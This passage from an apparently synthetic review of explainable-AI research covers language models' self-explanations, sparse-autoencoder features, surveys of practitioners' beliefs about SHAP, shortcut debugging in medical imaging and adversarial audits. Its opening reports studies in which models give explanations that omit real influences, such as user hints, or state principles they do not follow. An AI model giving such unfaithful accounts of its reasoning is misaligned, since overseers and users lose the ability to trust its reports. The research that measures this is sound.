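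Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who took the stated principle as a general rule would have expected it to drive straight on again.

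Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher (30% to 36%, against 28% to 33% for the substitutes), which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model with no access to the first one's computation still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of what helps the observer may be sensible reasoning about the case that any capable model could supply.

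Even the small remaining advantage is open to dispute. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The task was different and the models were much weaker, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it makes it harder to defend a general claim that models have self-knowledge.

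### How an explanation can omit a cause and still help

The hint tests and the prediction test can give different results for the same explanation, and both results can be correct. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease partly because of the patient's age and partly because the user hinted at the diagnosis, but its explanation mentions only age. The explanation fails the hint test, but it still helps an observer predict the model's answer for a younger patient. Omitting the hint would not lower its score on the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues, because that test changes only the patient's features.

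The tests also average over different cases. A hint test includes only answers that a hint has changed, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of its explanations are false in ordinary use. The prediction test averages over ordinary questions, where there is no obvious reason for a model's explanation to hide anything. Even the most helpful explanations in that test removed only about a third of the observers' errors, so they could still have omitted important information.

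Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests will become less informative as better models stop following hints. The objection is fair for hints at wrong answers, but it applies less to the user preferences that Gema and colleagues used, since a helpful model may have good reason to follow a user's preference and will probably continue to do so.

A self-explanation gives practitioners a reasonable first guess about how a model treats the ordinary features of a case, but it is poor evidence that some other influence was absent. Changing the suspected influence and running the model again is a better test. Karvonen and colleagues did this when Gemma-3-27B kept misdescribing the range of a random-number function in a piece of code. They suspected the parameter names, "max" and "min", and changed them to "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared in one of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30.

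### Labelled features inside the network

Some researchers look inside the network instead of relying on the model's own account. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Another language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. A user who sees the label "Golden Gate Bridge" may expect that the feature is active when the text concerns the bridge, that strengthening it (called steering) makes the model write about the bridge, and that it helps explain any answer during which it is active.

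*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two expectations with 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. It compared autoencoders with simpler methods, including giving the model a written instruction. Another was difference in means, which subtracts the average activity on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine ratings for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept.

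| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using labelled examples to choose features greatly improved detection but not steering. A feature that detects a concept well can therefore still be a poor way to control it.

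Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, as labels. Steering with these labels came close to LoRA's score on several sites but still scored lower than a written instruction. They kept only the features that best matched a tag, so the result shows that some features steer well, not that a typical labelled feature does.

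The third expectation has less support. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with labelled autoencoder features, or with either of two other tools that describe internal activity, than with the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Similar tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained an odd behaviour into a model. In those cases a label could reveal something absent from the prompt, while the causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the prompt.

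## Designing a survey of practitioners' expectations

Researchers can determine mathematically whether SHAP is stable or additive, but they need a study to find out whether practitioners expect it to be. Asking directly can create the expectation the study is meant to measure. For example, someone who has never thought about how explanations compare across similar applicants may well say yes when asked whether explanations should be consistent for similar cases. That answer is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the person wants consistency or believes SHAP provides it. Only the belief can produce an expectation gap.

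Researchers have used five main designs.

| Design | What people do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating abstract properties | Say how much they value "faithfulness" or "stability" | What people want | Whether they think a method provides it |
| Ranking criteria for a given use | Compare the same properties for auditing, debugging and so on | How priorities change with the task | Whether they think a method provides it |
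| Judging statements about a concrete explanation | Mark each statement true, false or impossible to tell | What people believe about that explanation | Whether the belief affects their work |
| Observed work | Do a realistic task, often while thinking aloud | How people use explanations and how well they decide | Beliefs that they never voice |
| Coding published claims | Nothing, because researchers classify papers instead | What other researchers claim and test | What practitioners expect |

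The third design is the most direct way to find expectation gaps, because a belief about a particular explanation can be right or wrong. Observing practitioners at work complements it, since a false belief matters more if people act on it.

### Rating and ranking criteria

Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), combined the first two designs. They listed 12 criteria for a good explanation, each with a short definition. For example, stability means that the explanation "remains consistent for similar cases I ask about". Thirty-five experts each imagined one AI application, such as a system for hiring or medical diagnosis, and rated from 1 to 5 how important each criterion was for several uses of explanations.

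Thirty-two crowd workers with investment experience then did the same for an AI investment adviser. Few of them knew anything about explanation methods, so they first practised on film recommendations and had to get at least half of the 12 practice tasks right. They skipped the question about improving a model, because most had never built one.

The table shows average ratings for three of the criteria, with both groups combined except in the first row. Comprehensibility means that the explanation is easy to understand.

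| Use of the explanation | Faithfulness | Stability | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model (experts only) | 4.61 | 4.27 | 3.94 |
| Judging what the system can do | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| Making a decision with the system's help | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.07 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 3.97 | 3.60 |

Faithfulness had the highest average over all uses (4.31) and stood out most for auditing. Translucence, which means making an explanation's limitations clear, was close behind (4.27). People therefore seem to want warnings about what an explanation can't support, although Liao and colleagues note that few methods provide them. The two groups differed most clearly on personalisation, or fitting the explanation to the user's needs, which the crowd workers rated 3.88 and the experts 3.14.

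These ratings help researchers decide which properties to work on, but they don't reveal expectation gaps. A person who gives stability a 5 may believe that SHAP is stable, may be bothered that it isn't, or may have no view about SHAP. Respondents can also give a 5 to properties that conflict. At the bank that approves everyone who earns more than $50,000, for example, SHAP can't be both faithful to the model and stable near the threshold. A researcher who wants to know which of the two matters more has to make people choose.

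### Judging statements about one explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people in the UK about concrete explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall;
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary;
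- a counterfactual;
- the full model, either a decision tree or the equation of a logistic regression.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation settles and one that it leaves open. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The bar chart, for example, shows whether glucose is the most important factor, but not whether raising body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because its bars show only the size of each feature's importance and not its direction.

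| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Full model | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39% directly, and the three approximate figures follow from their regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance on three of the four explanations. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. People most often over-read the two explanations they understood best.

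Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On the settled statements, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong for all four explanations. On the open statements, those who were wrong were more confident, and the difference was significant for feature importance and the full model. A survey that measured only confidence would therefore have missed the misreadings or even counted them as understanding.

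The study is good evidence that lay people read too much into explanations. Of its participants, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The explanations were exact, so the errors can't come from a poor approximation of the model. But some may come from what participants already believed. Many people think that a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and participants may have marked that statement true from general knowledge. A statement that nobody could judge from general knowledge would be a better test.

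### Watching people work

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measured people's decisions instead of their opinions. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases and decided whether each was risky. They always saw the model's score, and in some cases they also saw a bar chart of Shapley values. The chart had eight versions, which differed in how the method treats unknown features. No version made the decisions more accurate, but the charts consistently made people more confident. If the study had asked only how confident people felt, the charts would have seemed to work.

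Accuracy and confidence don't show what the analysts took the bars to mean. To find that out, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend asking people how well they think they understand a system, testing how well they actually understand it, and comparing the two (*Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar). They also recommend looking at each question separately, because correct answers to several easy questions can raise the total score enough to hide a mistake that many people make on another.

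Naqvi and colleagues combined several of these measures in sessions with novices and experts. Participants thought aloud while they explored the data, then answered ten multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The wrong options included plausible misreadings, so a wrong answer could reveal how someone had reasoned. Collecting this much detail took time and money. Sessions averaged 68 minutes and participants received $40 each, and only 23 people completed a session.

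### Counting what papers claim

Coding published papers is much cheaper and can show how often researchers test their methods on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

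The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed papers that described their work only as a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five evaluated a method with users, and Moshkovitz and colleagues' count of conference papers gave 11%. Tests on people are uncommon, but 0.7% is better treated as a lower limit than as an estimate.

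The quality of the 128 tests is also a problem. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many tests consisted of little more than asking participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained obvious errors. Both designs make a favourable answer likely regardless of what participants understood.

### How wording changes the answer

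Ambiguous names are the main problem with asking about abstract properties. A review that Timo Speith presented at the 2025 seminar found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, many with overlapping meanings. Stumpf and colleagues add that "faithfulness" can suggest belief or trust, which are unrelated to its technical meaning. Shanklin and colleagues showed that even people who know the technical meaning can have different claims in mind.

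A definition helps only if it describes one thing. Liao and colleagues defined completeness as covering everything the AI uses for its recommendations, or as helping the user understand many recommendations, and a respondent could want one without the other. Someone familiar with SHAP might also think of its sum property, which is often called completeness too. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, reviewed 42 studies with medical professionals and found that imprecise wording had led researchers to ask many questions with nearly the same purpose. It is safer to describe a consequence that respondents can judge, such as what would happen to the score if one feature changed, than to name the property.

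Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Xuan and colleagues gave some participants a true version of each settled statement and others a false version, then compared accuracy on the two to see whether negative wording had confused people. Accuracy was similar, so agreement bias was probably small. The comparison didn't cover the open statements, for which "true" and "false" are both wrong. A researcher can test those by giving half the respondents the opposite claim, for example that a change would lower the risk instead of raising it. If people agree with both versions about equally often, they are responding to the wording more than to the plot.

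People's answers about an imagined task may also differ from how they would act in a real one. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this about their ratings. It also applies to the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, in which respondents rated a model's readiness without having to deploy it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reduced the problem by asking about a recent project, although these answers depend on memory. Showing respondents a real explanation and asking what follows from it requires less imagination and doesn't rely on their memory of past work.

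### Who answers

Enthusiasts are probably more willing to answer a survey, and invitations passed between colleagues can increase this bias. Liao and colleagues wrote to 25 researchers who had published substantially on explainability and asked them to forward the invitation. Of the 35 experts who took part, 32 were researchers and three were data scientists, so the results mostly describe what researchers think users need.

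Suh and colleagues found that many studies had recruited college students in place of practitioners, even for methods that developers intended for doctors, pilots or security experts. It's hard to predict which way this biases the results. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants with a technical background did better on the settled statements but not detectably better on the open ones. Practitioners might over-read explanations as often as lay people do, or their training might protect them. Finding out requires a sample of practitioners, and it is possible to recruit one. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods daily.

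Recruiters also have to check that participants have the expertise they appear to have. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on LinkedIn and on Reddit forums about machine learning, and received 400 responses with high scores on a validated test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, the researchers found that most of these participants knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the task, so they excluded the whole round.

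They then recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts, and received 290 responses, of which 108 qualified. They also dropped a questionnaire on which people rated their own AI skills, because almost everyone in the first round had rated themselves highly. Even in the second round, the knowledge test predicted experience poorly. Seven of the 11 people they finally classed as novices had scored above the cutoff for experts, and one of the 12 experts had scored below it.

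An anonymous online survey without interviews would probably have kept the 400 responses. Keeping such responses could do more damage in a survey of expectations, because a good language model can give the textbook answer to a question about SHAP, which would make practitioners appear to have fewer false beliefs than they do. A reasonable safeguard is to ask at least a random part of the sample to explain some of their answers on a short video call.

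### How much a sample of 34 can show

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, eight of the 34 respondents, or 23.5%, had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the share in the population:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share in the sample, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In this survey, 8 of 34 people failed to check, which gives an interval from 12% to 40%.

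Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. Six of the 34 people worked in industry, and if three of them had given a particular answer, the confidence interval would run from 19% to 81%. A researcher needs about 280 people to estimate a share near 23.5% to within about five percentage points.

The interval also assumes a random sample. It doesn't account for who chose to respond, so surveying more people recruited the same way would narrow the interval, but possibly around the wrong number. A small sample can be enough to find out whether a misreading exists at all. If two practitioners explain the same mistake in their own words, that is good evidence that people make it, though not of how many do.

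### A short questionnaire on one SHAP plot

The sample below concerns a bank whose model gives each loan applicant a risk score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a lower predicted chance of repayment. The average score is 20, and the applicant in the sample scores 35. Respondents see these numbers in an ordinary SHAP bar chart.

| Feature | This applicant | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Account balance | $1,000 | +12 |
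| Length of the loan | 36 months | +6 |
| Age | 29 | −3 |
| Existing loans | 1 | 0 |

The instructions state that the plot shows exact interventional SHAP values, that the comparison group is all of the bank's applicants, and that respondents should answer from the plot alone. They give no information about the type of model.

Respondents first answer an open question: "In your own words, what does the +12 beside account balance mean?" They must answer before they see any statements, because the statements could suggest interpretations they would not have thought of themselves. They then mark each of the four statements "true", "false" or "cannot be told from this plot", and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

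| Expectation | Statement | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The model uses account balance for at least some applicants. | True | This version of SHAP gives zero to a feature that the model never uses. |
| Additivity | If only the account balance changed, to the average for all applicants, the score would fall by 12 points. | Cannot be told | This is right for a linear model, but a curved effect or an interaction could change the amount. |
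| Stability | A second applicant has almost the same data but a score of 60. All four of the second applicant's SHAP values are within 2 points of the first applicant's. | False | The second applicant's values must add up to 40, while the first applicant's add up to 15. |
| Causality | If the bank shortened this loan, the applicant would be more likely to repay it. | Cannot be told | The plot describes the model's score, not the effect of the loan's length on repayment. |

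Someone who gives the same answer to every statement gets at most two right. The causality statement is about the length of the loan because respondents can't work out the answer from general knowledge. A shorter loan leaves less time for something to go wrong, but it also raises the monthly payments. A statement about adding money to the account would be a poor choice, since most people would guess that extra savings help.

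The stability statement probably makes the question too easy, because the second score is a hint that something must differ. A random half of the respondents should therefore get a second version without that score, for which the correct answer is "cannot be told". Günther and colleagues show a case in which similar people of almost the same age have SHAP values with opposite signs. The second version also changes the other three statements:

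- For faithfulness, it claims that the model never uses the number of existing loans. The answer is "cannot be told", because positive and negative contributions can cancel out to zero.
- For additivity, it claims that the average score and the four SHAP values add up to 35, which is true.
- For causality, it claims that shortening the loan would make the applicant less likely to repay. The answer is still "cannot be told", so comparing the two versions can reveal agreement bias.

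The confidence ratings help separate respondents who hold a false belief from those who have no belief either way. A respondent who marks the additivity statement "true" with a confidence of 90 very probably holds the false belief, while one who does so with a confidence of 10 is probably guessing. "Cannot be told" with a confidence of 90 suggests the respondent knows the limits of the plot, but with a confidence of 10 it may mean "I don't know".

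A researcher should first try the questionnaire on a few practitioners who explain their choices aloud, because some will misread a statement rather than the plot. The correct answers also depend on which kind of SHAP values the instructions say the plot shows. For conditional SHAP values, the correct answer to the first statement would change to "cannot be told", since conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

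## Consequences for debugging models

Debugging a model means finding out why it makes mistakes, or will make them later, and correcting the cause. Suppose one hospital prints its initials in the corner of its X-rays, and a model for detecting knee arthritis has learned to rely on this tag instead of the knee itself. The tag is a spurious cue, or shortcut, because it predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a real pneumonia detector that relied on markers that differed between hospitals.

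A developer who uses explanations to find this fault goes through five steps, and a false expectation can mislead at each of them.

| Step | What the developer does | Expectation that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Thinks of the tag as a possible shortcut | Faithfulness: if the map looks normal, the model has no shortcut |
| Inspect | Looks at saliency maps for some X-rays | Stability: a few patients' maps represent everyone's |
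| Diagnose | Decides whether the model depends on the tag | Faithfulness: a bright tag proves that it does |
| Repair | Hides the tags and retrains | Additivity: the tag's contribution disappears and the others stay the same |
| Retest | Checks the new model | Causality: a map centred on the joint means the model will work elsewhere |

### Which faults attributions reveal

Faults can come from the training data, the model itself, or the inputs it receives after deployment. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced all three kinds of fault into image models and examined the resulting attribution maps. They measured the visual similarity between two maps using an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

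| Source | Planted fault | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All birds on a sky background, all dogs on bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Data | 10% of training labels swapped | An image's map looked similar whether its label was right or wrong (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Model | Random weights in place of trained ones | Some methods' maps hardly changed |
| Inputs | Pictures of clothes, given to models trained on other things | Maps often looked like those of a model trained on clothes, though most methods ranked the pixels quite differently |

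Maps fail to expose wrong labels because they show where the model found its evidence, which can be the dog's head whether the image is labelled "dog" or "bird". Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, are better suited to finding these errors. In a small trial with 50 mislabelled images, a developer who followed their ranking would have checked 11% of the training set on average before reaching the bad example, compared with about 50% in random order.

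Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale. They firmly rejected models trained on random labels, models with a reset final layer, and models tested on breeds absent from their training data, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could have seen without any map.

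The model that relied on backgrounds was a harder test, because participants saw it on the backgrounds it had learned, where its predictions could look fine. Its median rating was 2 with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a sound model. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Adebayo and colleagues correctly stress that some participants still recommended the faulty model, but two of the three methods do seem to have made people more doubtful. They also point out that participants may have judged the model by its predictions, because they know dogs. A developer who can't read X-rays wouldn't notice a wrong diagnosis so easily.

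### The hospital tag, with and without a suspicion

A developer who suspects that the model relies on the tag will choose X-rays that have one and generate a saliency map for the "arthritis" score. The map highlights the corner with the tag. A developer who doesn't suspect this may happen to look at X-rays without tags, and those maps may show nothing obviously wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured both situations. They trained a model to estimate children's age group from hand X-rays, after adding the tag "MGH" to every training image from one group. They compared its maps with those of a clean model, using the same similarity index. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate.

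| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and clean model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The faulty model's maps resemble a map of the tag (first row), which helps a developer who suspects the tag. But the clean model's maps resemble it only somewhat less (second row), even though that model ignores the tag. On a similar task with dog breeds, the clean model's plain gradient map resembled the ideal tag map more than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71). Some of this similarity may come from the large dark areas that such maps share, but a bright tag is still weak evidence that the model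 uses it.

The third row concerns the developer with no suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue, but for three of the four methods the similarity is weak by their own standard, so the two models' maps do differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation and argues that some methods may be effective for unknown cues after all. Both could be right, because the maps may contain a trace of the fault, but a developer normally has only the one model and no clean twin to compare it with.

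### The direct test

To settle whether the model depends on the tag, the developer should change the tag and run the model again. Adebayo and colleagues add it to images that lack it. Their spurious score is the chance that an image moves into the tag's class j when it receives the tag, given that the model had put it in another class:

$$P\bigl[f(x_{\text{with tag}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

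They count a model as faulty if the score is above 0.85 and as clean if it is below 0.1.

The developer can also run the test in reverse by painting over the tag with the surrounding background and, as a control, painting over an equally large patch in another corner. If only the first change alters the predictions, the model depends on the tag. A model that can also recognise the hospital by its scanner may keep its prediction when the tag disappears, so it helps to test both adding and removing the tag.

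The developer can also check subgroups. Imagine 1,000 test X-rays and a model that predicts arthritis whenever it finds a tag:

| | Patients with arthritis | Patients without arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 450, all correct | 50, all wrong |
| No tag | 50, all wrong | 450, all correct |

The model's overall accuracy is 90%, but it misses every untagged patient with arthritis. Comparing subgroups requires no editing, so it also works for cues that are hard to remove, such as the type of scanner. It doesn't prove that the model uses the tag, since untagged patients might have milder arthritis that any model would miss. Editing the tag tests whether the model uses it, and the subgroup results then show how much harm the shortcut does.

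### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

All of this requires someone to think of the tag. In a second experiment from 2022, 200 people, about a quarter of them machine-learning researchers or practitioners, rated dog-breed models for deployment. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. Participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5, whether or not they had been warned. With SmoothGrad, the median was 3 in both groups. The only group that rejected the model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names. TCAV can't help people who don't know which concept to name, and participants who used it without the warning gave the model a median of 3.

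Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that a practitioner must know in advance which specific cues to test seems too strong. When LIME listed "Posting" as evidence in the classifier of religious posts, a reader could spot the problem just by knowing that the word has nothing to do with religion, without having suspected the message headers beforehand. Likewise, a developer who has never thought about tags may notice one if an explanation highlights it.

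The developer still has to come across a tagged image. If 10% of the X-rays have tags, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of containing at least one. If only 1% have tags, the chance is 18%. Inspecting maps also works only if people can see the cue. When the cue was a slightly blurred background instead of a tag, the faulty hand model's maps scored only 0.13 to 0.21 for similarity to the ideal map. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, add that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans although people can't see which features reveal it. They propose comparing attributions statistically across a dataset instead of inspecting images one by one.

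Several other methods search many explanations at once. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters attribution maps, so that a group of images that the model classifies for an odd reason stands out. The 2019 paper that introduced SpRAy also reported a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps over a dataset and reports a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy, so an ordinary performance test could have missed it.

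Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, did something similar for sound. They cut out the segments that explained a classifier's decisions, had audio-language models describe them, and had another language model list the recurring concepts. They found that one classifier recognised applause by the laughter that accompanied it. The method didn't need a list of suspected shortcuts, but Bolaños and colleagues had built the datasets to control which shortcuts were present, so they knew what the method should find when they judged the results. A developer still has to decide whether a recurring concept is a shortcut, since relying on laughter to recognise applause could be a fault in one product and a useful use of context in another.

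### From diagnosis to repair

In tabular data, several columns may identify the hospital, and this can hide the fault. Suppose that in an additive model, where age is unrelated to the hospital, conditional SHAP gives the hospital's code number a value of 2 and the patient's age a value of 1. The code ranks first. If the table also has columns for the city, the scanner and the department, each of which identifies the hospital exactly, the value of 2 is split equally among the four columns. Each gets 0.5, so age ranks first. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the attributions, even though the model makes the same predictions on all real data.

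Interventional SHAP avoids this, but its unrealistic inputs can lead the developer to investigate a fault that no patient's data will ever trigger. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a third feature is always the product of the first two, so the model was never trained on values that break this rule.

Hiding the tags and retraining is the obvious repair, but it produces a new model, which may learn to recognise the hospital by its scanner instead. A developer who expects additivity may assume that the repair only removes the tag's contribution and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The direct test therefore has to include likely substitutes for the tag, such as the scanner.

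Developers can also use explanations to repair a model. Some methods penalise the model during training for giving weight to the wrong region. Another, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, generates altered images that would change the model's decision and adds them to the training data with suitable labels. Delzer and Bender compared three explanation-based methods with two others on image tasks with strong shortcuts and little data. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent.

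This is evidence that explanations can help with debugging, but someone has to find the shortcut first. All the methods except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation needed group labels, such as which images contain the tag. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to find the groups automatically, it worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

Small groups also make retesting unreliable. The validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so high average accuracy is weak evidence that a repair worked. The patients who would reveal the problem are rare. If the repaired model is right about four of five tagged patients without arthritis, the 95% interval for its accuracy on such patients runs from 38% to 96%, which is too wide for a developer to choose between two repairs. Collecting data from more of these patients would probably help more than producing more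 saliency maps.

### Inputs from a new hospital

After deployment, a developer might hope that an odd-looking saliency map will reveal a wrong prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They evaluated 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly the map for each decision concentrated on the chest. If sensible maps accompany correct predictions, this score should be higher for correct findings than for false alarms.

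The table shows how often that was true for a random pair of one correct finding and one false alarm, using the convolutional network. Guessing would give 50%.

| Hospital | Map score | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48% | 65% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

Combining the two scores didn't help. The results rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point for either network at any site. In Hanoi, the combination made the convolutional network's error detection about two points worse. After accounting for confidence, concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so the rule learned at the training hospital adjusted the scores in the wrong direction in Hanoi.

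One of the faults at Stanford was in the cut-off score above which the convolutional network reported edema (fluid in the lungs). The network had caught 42% of patients with edema at the training hospital but caught fewer than 1% at Stanford, even though it still ranked patients with edema well above those without. A saliency map can't show this fault because it explains the score, not the cut-off. A modest set of labelled X-rays from the new hospital would reveal the fault and allow the developer to correct it.

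Explanations have helped people only slightly in choosing between models for unfamiliar data. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 crowd workers explanations of two models that predict rental prices. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and the test listings came from New York. The workers had to say which model would be more accurate in practice. With SHAP, 61.6% of the answers were correct, against 54.8% with random numbers presented as an explanation. A developer would want much higher accuracy before choosing a model this way.

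### Benchmark scores and human performance

Developers often use automatic measures of explanation quality to choose between versions of SHAP. The fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues shows that these measures may be poor predictors of how clear users find the explanations. Of the eight versions, the one that replaces unknown features with zeros did best on a test that deletes features in order of importance, but participants found its explanations the least clear. The version with the shortest effective list of features was also among the most confusing.

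None of the measures had a positive association with clarity or confidence. They couldn't have predicted differences in accuracy either, because no version reliably changed accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds with no chart. But with conditional SHAP, the odds of reporting higher confidence rose by 58%. People made many more mistakes when the model's score was wrong, which is when a tool for catching errors would need to help.

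Oliveira e Silva and colleagues still consider the measures valuable for debugging. They may be right, but their study doesn't test this, because participants judged transactions rather than looking for faults in a model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a more suitable experiment. Participants receive a model with at least one known fault, along with its predictions and explanations, and suggest changes. The researchers apply the changes and compare the model's test performance before and after. A control group without explanations would show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

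## Consequences for auditing models

A developer debugging a model wants the explanation to be right, because a wrong one wastes the developer's own time. In an audit, one party explains the model and another checks it, and their interests may conflict. A bank that has rejected an applicant would prefer an explanation that nobody can dispute, while the applicant would prefer one that exposes a mistake or discrimination. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the developer's situation cooperative and the bank's adversarial. They argue that methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations are useful in cooperative situations but can't fulfil legal duties of transparency in adversarial ones.

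### How open choices favour the explainer

Developers can treat disagreement between explanation methods as a nuisance, or even as a source of ideas. When a bank is audited, however, it usually chooses the method, so it can pick whichever defensible explanation suits it best. Bordt and colleagues describe four such choices and illustrate each with simple data.

| Choice | Illustration |
|---|---|
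| Method | For one person in census data, SHAP gave a large attribution to age, while a counterfactual-based method gave its largest to capital gains |
| Settings and selection | On German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals |
| Model | On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently |
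| Reference data | In an invented example, comparing a person with one group instead of everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to another |

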